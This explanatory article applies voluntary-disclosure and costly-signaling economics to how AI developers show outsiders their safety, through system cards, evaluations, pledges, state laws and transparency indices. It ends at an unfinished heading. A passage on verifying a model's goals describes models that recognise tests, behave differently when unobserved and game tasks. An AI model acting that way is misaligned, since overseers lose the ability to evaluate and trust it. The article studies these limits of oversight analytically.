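# Voluntary disclosure and costly signaling of safety by AI developers

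## What can an AI developer show outsiders about safety?

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases AI models, knows more about the safety of its models than the people who buy them, regulate them or are affected by them. Developers try to narrow this gap by publishing documents and research, inviting outsiders to test their models, making promises and occasionally postponing a release. Economists have studied the same problem in other markets since the 1970s. They study when a seller will reveal what it knows (voluntary disclosure) and when outsiders can infer it from the seller's conduct (costly signaling). Applied to AI, both questions concern whether outsiders can tell a safer developer from a less safe one.

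Suppose a hospital network is choosing between two models to summarize patient records. Each developer has published a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Both cards conclude that the model is safe to deploy. The hospital's purchasing officer cannot inspect how either company trained its model and does not know either safety team. The claim of safety should have little influence on her choice, because a developer with a badly tested model would make the same claim.

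### Terms

The terms used here come from economics, and the example of a homeowner hiring a roofer illustrates them. The roofer's *type* is how careful his work is, which the homeowner cannot see. For AI, the type is how safe a developer or its model is. *Verifiable information* is information that its holder can withhold but cannot fake, because anyone who sees it can check it. The roofer can choose not to show his insurance certificate, but if he shows it, the homeowner can call the insurer. *Cheap talk* is a costless, nonbinding statement that the listener cannot check, such as "we take pride in our work." A *costly signal* is an action that informs outsiders because it costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one. The roofer's equivalent is a written guarantee of free repairs for ten years, which costs a careless roofer more because his roofs leak more often.

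A market is in equilibrium when nobody gains by changing course alone. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types act differently, so outsiders can tell them apart, as when only careful roofers offer the guarantee. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike and outsiders learn nothing, as when every roofer paints "quality roofing" on their van.

Spending can signal that a firm is careful only if the cost or payoff differs between careful and careless firms. If a careless roofer pays as much for a full-page advertisement as a careful one, and wins as many customers with it, a homeowner cannot tell from the advertisement which kind of roofer placed it, however much it cost.

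As a hypothetical example, suppose the hospital's purchasing officer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a given developer is safe. If safe and unsafe developers alike print "safe to deploy," reading the phrase doesn't change her estimate. If the system card also contains something that every safe developer would publish but only one in five unsafe developers could, Bayes's rule raises her estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. The strength of the evidence from any system card item, pledge or pause therefore depends on how much more often a safe developer would produce it than an unsafe one.

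Theory predicts that every developer but the worst will reveal verifiable information about safety, because buyers interpret silence as bad news. It also predicts that cheap talk, meaning claims that listeners can't verify, will be credible only to the extent that the speaker wants what the listeners want.

### The channels

Most outsiders start with the system card. Much of it reports the results of evaluations, in which researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses to find out what it can do or whether it behaves badly. The card can give few details about how the developer reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Buyers read system cards to choose a product, governments read them to see what a new model can do, and rivals look in them for hints about the developer's methods.

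Safety research consists of papers and posts on how to test or control models, some of which describe failures the developer found in its own products. It reaches a narrower audience of other researchers, including people the developer would like to hire and people at competing companies who may copy the techniques.

An external evaluator is a government institute or independent organization that tests a developer's model or examines its practices. The findings are most useful to governments and large buyers, but how much they see depends on the contract. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes widely varying terms. Some evaluators could publish without the company's approval if they tested the released model, while others had to let the company review and possibly redact their findings. OpenAI made the final decision about what went into its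 system cards.

A pledge is a promise about future conduct. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they promised, among other things, to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Governments consider such promises when deciding whether to legislate, as do staff when deciding whether to stay. A delay or a pause, by contrast, is an action, and the developer usually gives a reason for it. Investors notice because a late product earns nothing in the meantime, as do rivals, who gain time.

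Rivals also have an interest in seeing evidence of a developer's safety. As the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* in 2024, a developer that cannot tell whether its competitors are taking precautions has a reason to cut corners itself, for fear of falling behind.

Brundage's essay is an early statement of the whole problem. He defined credibly signaling benignness as demonstrating that an AI system, or an organization that develops or deploys one, "is not a significant danger to third parties." He preferred "benignness" to "safety" because people in AI often use "safety" to mean avoiding accidents, and he wanted to include malicious use. In his account, outsiders should have high confidence that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or guard its technology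 so poorly that thieves could cause one. They should also be confident that its statements about risks, mitigations, and how people use the technology are complete and accurate. Finally, they should be confident that it has no current plan to harm anyone, and that they would see signs well in advance if that changed.

It is harder for a developer to show that its published test results are complete than to show that they are accurate. If it runs twenty tests and publishes only the fifteen flattering results, it has said nothing false, and a hospital could rerun all fifteen without learning that the other five exist.

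Brundage thought evidence of this quality was inherently hard to give, because a general-purpose technology has both harmful and harmless uses, and disclosing the information that would settle the matter may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Even cars, a far narrower technology, can be hard to vouch for. He cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel engines ran cleaner whenever their software detected an emissions test. He was somewhat encouraged by arms control, where hostile states agreed on on-site inspections of each other's nuclear weapon facilities, and by chemical plants, where inspectors work without revealing trade secrets. But he wrote that none of the AI industry's pre-release testing had come close to his standard.

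### Four kinds of claim

A developer's claims about safety can concern test results, safeguards in place, company practices or the model's goals. An outsider would need something different to check each of these four kinds of claim.

**Test results** are the easiest to check. If a developer reports that its model failed 90% of a set of hacking tasks, anyone with the model, the tasks and the same settings can repeat the test. The score is therefore close to verifiable information, but developers may keep the tasks private or test a version that differs from the one they release. Drawing a conclusion from the score is harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. The hospital might confirm every number in both cards and still not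 know how either model will handle a confusing patient file.

**Safeguards in place** are measures that stop a capable model from doing harm, such as refusals to help with a pathogen, monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, and strict controls that protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft. Outsiders can test the public-facing safeguards by attacking them. One successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can get past them, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove it. Protections inside the company are harder to verify, because publishing enough detail for outsiders to check them would also help thieves. A developer can also change a safeguard after an evaluator has tested it, for example by loosening a filter a week later.

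**Company practices** include who reviews a risk assessment before release, whether that person can block the release, and whether the company follows its own published rules. Experiments on the model can't settle claims about these practices. Someone has to look inside the company, so outsiders depend on employees who speak up or on *certification*, which is a third party's statement, based on access the public lacks, that a claim is true or that a developer meets a standard. Brundage suggested neutral auditors who could attest to a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for instance when a developer has deceptively chosen which model to let the auditors see.

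**The model's goals** are the hardest thing to show. A developer may say that its model has no aims that conflict with those of its users, but most of the evidence is the model's behavior in tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. If a model knows it is being watched, its good behavior is consistent with more than one set of goals. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned, in a statement quoted by NPR, that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe they are unobserved. Mallen was more optimistic about current systems, and saw pretty strong evidence that when they game a task, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal beyond it.

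An AI model's goals pose a further difficulty because the developer may not know them either. A developer generally knows whether its claims about test results, safeguards or practices are true, and the problem is how to convey that knowledge. The economic models assume an informed seller and an uninformed buyer, but here both may be uninformed. Brundage's list has no separate entry for this case. He asked about the developer's plans, and a model with unintended aims would presumably come under accidents.

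In the two cards, "safe to deploy" is a conclusion the developer drew from all four kinds of claim, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. The purchasing officer can trust it only as much as the weakest claim it depends on.

### What the law already requires

As of December 2026, the law requires some of these disclosures and leaves the rest voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can appear in a system card (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible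 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), adds a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, and the European Commission applies further duties to the few most advanced models. Signing the Commission's code of practice, one way to demonstrate compliance, is optional. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Developers in the United States therefore still decide for themselves whether to invite outside testers, publish their safety research, release the full results and methods behind their summaries, make pledges or delay a launch.

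The state rules may still change. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors is now revising it to displace only the less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

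Much of the information that European law requires developers to disclose goes to the regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The American state laws give the public more to read, but in all three states a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore often know that something is missing, which they would not know if a voluntary document left it out.

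Illinois goes furthest toward certification. The auditor must see the unredacted material, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the outcome. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers compliance with the act's requirements, including whether the company follows its framework, so an auditor could sign it without testing a model. NPR's statement in September that no law mandates third-party evaluations is therefore still mostly correct.

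All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle this makes such statements more than cheap talk, because a liar risks a penalty that an honest developer does not. But the penalties are modest. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to those penalties. Someone also has to discover that the statement was false, which is easiest for statements about test results and hardest for statements about a model's goals. The prohibition also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely and reasonably misjudges its model's goals does not violate it.

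## Why does theory expect safe developers to reveal everything?

The prediction that every developer but the worst will reveal what it can prove about its safety goes back to two papers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller could profit by hiding poor quality. He considered the seller who would be most tempted to try, a monopolist whose customers buy only once. He found that even this seller could not mislead buyers, as long as it could make statements at no cost and buyers could check them later. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and chooses which to show.

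Grossman uses the example of a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may print the exact number on the box, a minimum or nothing, but he is not allowed to lie. If he prints nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three." If he prints "at least six," they should assume six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers pay for the smallest number consistent with what he prints, so he does best by printing the true count.

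### Four developers

Suppose four developers have models that score 80, 60, 40 and 20 on a safety test. Customers know the four scores but not which developer has which. Each user pays a developer $1 for each point they expect its model to have scored. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false score.

If all four developers stay silent, customers expect the average from each, and each earns 50. The developers with 80 and 60 can earn more by publishing. Once they do, only the developers with 40 and 20 are silent, so a silent developer earns 30, and the developer with 40 publishes too. The last developer earns 20 whether it publishes or not. Economists call this chain of reasoning *unraveling*.

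The developer with 40 would prefer that everyone stay silent, because it would then earn 50. It publishes because a silent developer earns less than 40 once the two safer developers have published. Total revenue is 200 either way, so publication only moves money from the two less safe developers to the two safer ones.

These steps describe how customers reason, and they need not happen one after another in a real market. Grossman stressed that buyers can draw the inference without any experience of the seller, because they can work out which sellers would profit from silence. The argument therefore suits AI, where customers are often judging a model they have never used. It also applies to a single developer whose score is equally likely to be any of the four, because that developer faces the same choice.

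The same reasoning works with any number of possible scores. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University slides by Smith, gives the example of students whose grade averages are equally likely to be anywhere between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 show their grades, the rest are expected to average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 shows theirs too. The expected average for those still silent then falls to 2.45, and so on down to 2.0.

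### The proof

Smith's proof, put in terms of developers and their scores, runs as follows.

1. Let P be what customers pay a silent developer. A developer that publishes earns its true score, so every developer with a score above P publishes.
2. A developer with a score below P stays silent, because P is more than it would earn by publishing. The silent developers are therefore the ones with scores of P or less.
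3. In equilibrium customers are right on average, so P must equal the average score of the silent developers. In symbols, P = E[s | s ≤ P], where s is a developer's score and E stands for the average.
4. If no number in a group exceeds P, the group's average is below P unless every number in it equals P. So no silent developer can score below P. Since any developer below P would be silent, there are none, and P is the lowest possible score.

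In the example, only P = 20 works. P = 50 fails at step 3 because the developers scoring 50 or less average 30. P = 30 also fails because the only developer scoring 30 or less has a score of 20.

In Milgrom's version of the argument, a salesman can always show all his data, so he never accepts less than the full data would earn him. Buyers who reason correctly don't overestimate or underestimate quality on average, across everything the salesman might have known, so on average he earns exactly what the full data would earn. He can never earn more, because he would have to earn less in some other case to keep the average the same. In the example, each developer earns at least its own score and the four together earn 200, the sum of their scores, so each must earn exactly its score.

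*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), a later survey of this field, uses the term "persuasion games" for situations like this, in which one or more sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do. The 1981 paper had already noted an odd alternative outcome, in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report. The salesman then has no reason to say anything useful, so the buyer loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom excluded this outcome by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest on any report he receives, including one he didn't expect. That requirement is reasonable for a diamond buyer but less safe for system cards, because customers who never open them give developers no commercial reason to make them informative.

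Grossman concluded from his theorem that where disclosure is free, a government that already forbids sellers to lie has no need to make them disclose. By that reasoning, California needs its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk but could drop its requirement that developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. Grossman told readers to treat his conclusion "with extreme caution," however, because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He also thought broad disclosure duties were useful when buyers have no idea what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. But under such duties, he thought, sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much that buyers can no longer find what matters.

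### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

One requirement of the theorem is that the developer knows the fact in question. Developers usually do, except perhaps when the fact is what goals their model has. But customers care about how the model will behave when they use it, and even a test score is only a clue to that. No developer fully knows how its model will behave, so unraveling could reveal only the evidence the developer has.

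Full disclosure also requires that outsiders know the developer has the information. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. A hospital choosing a model can assume that a large developer has run some safety tests, but it doesn't know which ones. If the system card reports nothing about errors in patient records, the hospital can't tell whether the model did badly or nobody tested it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive, so the seller can pass off a bad result as no result.

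Milgrom's model also requires, as he acknowledged, that buyers can verify both the data and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Someone reading a system card can't verify that statement. He also considered the case where a buyer has room for only some of the data. Suppose a developer has run twenty comparable tests and the buyer has time for five results. In the equilibrium he described, the developer reports its five best results, and the buyer correctly assumes that each of the other fifteen was no better than the worst of those five. The buyer can assume this only because she knows there were twenty tests. Milgrom suggested studying a seller with an unknown amount of data but did not pursue it.

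The argument for full disclosure assumes that disclosing involves no expense, effort or risk. A developer can publish a score easily, but publishing how a safeguard works may help attackers or rivals. Explaining also takes effort, as Grossman pointed out. He wrote that a doctor might have contributed a great deal to the study of ulcers, but that making a patient understand the contribution could take four years of medical training. A purchasing officer would have much the same trouble understanding a technical account of how a model's safeguards work.

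Outsiders must be able to check what the developer discloses. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A model's failure rate on a published set of hacking tasks is like the diamond's weight, while the claim that "our model shares human values" is closer to the doctor's claim.

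Grossman proposed warranties for quality that a seller can't prove. A carmaker may be unable to show how well it builds its cars, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, which anyone can see. In his model, both good and bad sellers end up offering full coverage, so buyers don't learn the quality but no longer need to. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate a hospital for errors in AI-generated summaries. The promise would be worth much less for a catastrophe that caused more damage than the developer could pay for.

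Full disclosure depends on outsiders being skeptical of silence. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything withheld is as unfavorable as it could be. Real people may be more trusting. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants guessed too high when another player withheld a number from them, and the players who withheld numbers profited from it.

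Finally, everyone must agree on which results are better. Grossman ranked products by what buyers would pay for them and assumed that all buyers were identical. AI developers publish for audiences that want different things. A cybersecurity firm may want a model that finds software flaws well, while a government may see the same skill as a danger. If a developer leaves out such a result, its readers can't all assume the same worst case, because they disagree about which result would be worst.

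Of the four kinds of claim, only some test results come close to meeting all these conditions. The closest are scores on a well-known public test that any developer can run cheaply and that all buyers interpret the same way. If three developers publish their scores on such a test and a fourth does not, buyers have good reason to think badly of the fourth. Claims about safeguards fall short mainly on the cost condition, and claims about company practices fall short mainly on the checking condition. If every developer could cheaply have an auditor certify its practices, and buyers knew this, the lack of a certificate would be a bad sign. Claims about a model's goals fit worst because they fall short on both the checking condition and the condition about what the developer knows.

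### When outsiders can use the information against the developer

Unraveling also requires that the safer developer gain by proving how safe it is. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies situations in which the informed party gains nothing by revealing everything. As in the 1981 models, statements are free and truthful, but here the listener can use what he learns to drive a harder bargain. In one example, a buyer can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product before he sets the price. If she proves that it is worth exactly $80 to her, he charges $80 and she gains nothing from buying it.

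The same could happen between a developer and a regulator. Suppose a regulator wants a developer to spend as much as possible on safety each year. The regulator can make one demand, and the developer either accepts it or withdraws its product. The developer's limit, the most it would spend before withdrawing, is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100 million. The developer can prove facts about its limit by opening its accounts.

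Full disclosure is an equilibrium because the regulator assumes that a silent developer can afford $100 million and demands that sum, so no developer gains by staying silent. But complete silence is also an equilibrium. The regulator then does best by demanding $50 million, which half of developers accept. A developer with a limit of $80 million pays $30 million less than its limit. A developer with a limit of $40 million withdraws, and proving its limit would not help, because the regulator would then demand the full $40 million.

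Developers could also disclose partially, by proving only whether their limit is above or below $50 million. The regulator would still demand $50 million from those above, but only $25 million from those below. The table gives the averages across all possible limits, in millions of dollars, counting a developer that withdraws as spending and keeping nothing.

| What the developer proves | Average safety spending | Average amount the developer keeps |
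|---|---|---|
| Its exact limit | 50 | 0 |
| Only whether its limit is above or below 50 | 31.25 | 15.6 |
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 |

Partial disclosure leaves both the regulator and the developer better off than silence does, because fewer developers withdraw. The regulator would prefer full disclosure, but the developer would not. The theory does not determine whether silence, partial disclosure or full disclosure will occur.

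Ali and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It compares an informed party that chooses what to show once it knows its type with one that commits beforehand to a rule about what the listener will learn. Almost any pair of average payoffs that such a rule could produce can also arise in some equilibrium without commitment. The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the informed party never gains by revealing its type completely. Second, for every statement it could make, there is some type that no party able to make that statement would want to be mistaken for. Third, a technical continuity condition ensures that slight changes in the listener's beliefs can steer his response without much reducing his payoff. The result also requires many possible types, each individually unlikely, and it can fail when there are only two.

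In 2008 the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that people who were free to disclose their results would in practice have to. This concern makes sense if unraveling is the only possible outcome, but in the model of Ali and colleagues, allowing disclosure can leave the insured person better or worse off than a ban would, depending on which equilibrium occurs.

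Their analysis does not overturn the 1981 result. In one case they included, the informed party always wants the listener to think more highly of it, and the listener matches his response to that party's type. Full disclosure is then the only outcome, as it is for the four developers and their customers. A regulator that fined developers for low scores would not change this, because a developer with 80 would still gain by showing that it is not the one with 20. Unraveling may fail when a good result brings no reward, for example if a regulator takes whatever level of safety a developer proves it can afford and makes it that developer's legal minimum. The listener in the model cannot promise in advance to limit his response. A regulator that could, perhaps by fixing its requirements for several years, would give safer developers one less reason to keep quiet.

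## Why is a developer's silence not read as bad news?

If AI buyers read silence as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, a developer that disclosed little would lose business to one that disclosed more, and nearly all developers would disclose whatever they could prove. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

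### What developers disclosed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 questions about the company and its flagship model, with a point for each question the company has answered publicly in enough detail. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

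| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | up |
| Writer | 72 | up |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new |
| xAI | 14 | new |

The 17-point drop in the average overstates how much disclosure declined. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, and now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The mix of companies changed too. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Mistral, whose score fell furthest,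 wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to build its model, and the resulting carbon emissions, in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), so the scores describe models that are now more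 than a year old.

A company can earn a high total without disclosing much about safety, because it also gets points for reporting its water use or its organization chart. The questions about testing are more relevant. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits.

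Some developers published the usual documents late or not at all. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google had publicly committed to releasing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and it drew scrutiny from British lawmakers when it published them late. Many companies did publish a card or report, but six of the 13 companies scored, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

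By September 2026 most of the best-known developers were publishing cards for at least some models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection based on these documents, covers 28 models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. It is only a selection, so a model's absence doesn't mean its developer published no card. Gemini 2.5 is missing, for instance, although Google eventually published a card for it. The newer cards also aren't good evidence of unraveling, because since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish much of what goes into one. And even a card as long as the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Free Systems puts at 28,000 words, can omit results.

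Disclosure may have drawbacks for a developer, such as helping its rivals. Even without these drawbacks, a developer may stay silent because buyers may not know whether it has anything to disclose, or because they may think too highly of developers that say nothing.

### When the developer may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's later earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) also analyzed this explanation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

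Suppose 1,000 developers have models whose scores on a safety test would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers again pay $1 for each point they expect. Two hundred never ran the test and cannot prove they didn't. Their models would have averaged 50, so customers who assumed the worst about every silent developer would undervalue these 200. Customers therefore pay a silent developer something, and any tested developer whose score would earn less than that does better by staying silent.

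The price of a silent developer's model settles at $30.90 because that is what the silent group's models are worth on average. About 247 tested developers score less than 30.9 and stay silent, and their average is about 15.5. The 200 untested developers average 50, which brings the average of the whole group up to 30.9. The untested developers lose out, because their models are worth $50 on average but sell for $30.90, the same as a model that scored 10.

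Smith derives the general condition. Let p be the probability that a developer has no result, μ the average score, and F(t) the probability that a model would score below t. Let T be the score below which a tested developer stays silent.

1. The silent group consists of untested developers, who make up a share p of all developers and average μ, and tested developers with scores below T, who make up a share (1 − p)F(T).
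2. A developer that scored exactly T earns the same whether it publishes or not. T must therefore equal the average of the silent group: T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T) × E(s | s < T)] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)], where E(s | s < T) is the average of the scores below T.
3. Multiplying out and integrating by parts leaves p(μ − T) = (1 − p) × ∫F(t)dt, with the integral running from the lowest possible score up to T.

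The left side of the last equation is what the untested developers lose because customers suspect them. The right side is what the developers with bad scores gain by hiding among them. In the example, each side totals about $3,820.

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the solution is T = 100√p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that a developer has no result (p) | Tested developers publish scores above | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
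|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 20% | 30.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 5% | 18.3 | 22% | 78% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

Even a 1 percent chance that a developer has no result lets every developer with a score below 9 hide it. But Smith shows that T, the score below which developers hide their results, is always below the average, so a tested developer with an above-average score always publishes.

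He also shows that if scores follow a bell curve, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the average score. Suppose everyone knows that one developer's models tend to score 20 points higher than another's. The first developer's customers expect 20 points more even when it is silent, so its threshold for publishing is also 20 points higher, and it publishes no more often than the second. So a reputation for safety would not explain why one company discloses more than another.

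Buyers can infer more from a developer's silence about a test when the developer is more likely to have run it. Smith thinks Dye's explanation fits drug trials better than earnings forecasts, because investors can't predict when trial results will arrive, whereas a company always knows something about its own earnings. A hospital can be almost certain that a large developer has tried its model on the best-known coding and mathematics tests, so silence about those is bad news. If the developer says nothing about errors in patient records, the hospital should lower its estimate of the model only a little, because the developer may never have counted them.

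### Choosing not to test

A developer can also decide not to find out how safe its system is. Jin and colleagues credit Matthews and Postlewaite's 1985 paper *Quality Testing and Disclosure* with the idea that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

Whether running a test pays depends on what outsiders can see. In the example with 200 untested developers, customers can't tell who ran the test, and an untested developer earns $30.90. A developer that runs it earns its score if that is above 30.9 and $30.90 otherwise, or about $55 on average. So any developer that can run the test for less than $24 should run it, even if it later hides the result. If tests are cheap, nearly every developer will have run them, and buyers have little reason to believe that a silent one hasn't. Not having run the test is a more believable excuse when the test is expensive,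 such as a months-long study with human participants.

Suppose the law requires developers to publish every result but doesn't require them to test. Customers then know that a silent developer has no result, and they pay it $50. A developer that tests also earns $50 on average, so any cost of testing is a reason not to test. A bad result may bring further costs, because employees will expect the company to fix the problem and a plaintiff's lawyer may ask when the company learned of it. A law that requires publication can therefore leave the public with less information unless it also specifies which tests developers must run.

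### When buyers trust silence

Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence even when they know the developer has a result. Jin and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate this possibility. Every player knew that the informed player had the information, disclosing it was free, and lying was impossible.

In one experiment, 324 paid participants played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

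Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90 percent of the time and 3s more than 80 percent. But they reported only 44.5 percent of 2s and 11.0 percent of 1s. Senders usually gained by withholding a 2, because receivers who heard nothing guessed more than 2 on average unless they got feedback.

The feedback after each round showed both players the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings. The table shows the average of the numbers senders withheld and the average guess receivers made when senders reported nothing.

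| Group | Withheld number, all rounds | Guess, all rounds | Withheld number, last 15 rounds | Guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Receivers who learned they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time. With this feedback, receivers were almost exactly right by the end, and senders came to report more of their 2s. Without it, receivers were still guessing about half a point too high after 30 rounds.

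Senders understood receivers better than receivers understood senders. Senders with fixed roles estimated afterward that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average when they heard nothing, close to the actual average of 2.24. Receivers in the groups without feedback thought that senders had reported about 27 percent of their 2s, but senders had reported about 42 percent. Receivers therefore believed that silence concealed more 2s than it did. In the groups with changing roles, senders and receivers were largely the same people. They withheld bad numbers themselves and still overestimated the numbers that others withheld.

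Jin and colleagues tried two other remedies, and neither helped much. In an extra round with stakes ten times as high, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. The researchers also showed some players how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, but those players' guesses did not significantly improve. AI buyers have less information than this about developers.

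Most receivers, however, were close to either full skepticism or full trust, and in the 2021 journal version Jin and colleagues concluded that "many" receivers, rather than all, were too trusting. A developer deciding whether to publish a bad result would therefore want to know whether its buyers are skeptical or trusting.

### Do AI buyers get feedback?

Jin and colleagues expect more unraveling when buyers quickly find out the quality of what they bought, as with the crunchiness of a cereal, than when they don't, as with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. A hospital will soon notice if a model is slow or formats its summaries badly, but it may take months to notice that the model sometimes leaves out allergies. The hospital may never learn from using the model whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

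Receivers in the feedback group also saw the withheld number right after guessing, but AI buyers rarely see a withheld test result. Buyers have little time to learn about any one model. Free Systems lists nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026, or about one every two months.

When every product is new, people may not learn to read silence as bad news even if they get quick feedback. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo of films that studios withheld from critics until release. These films tended to be worse, and audiences didn't fully allow for that, even though filmgoers learn within a couple of hours whether a film is good.

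A large customer, such as a hospital network, can ask the developer for its test results on patient records and refuse to buy without them. If enough customers do so, the developer has a reason to run the test and publish the results. An individual who uses a chatbot at home has no such leverage and little reason to read the system card.

### Untested developers or trusting buyers?

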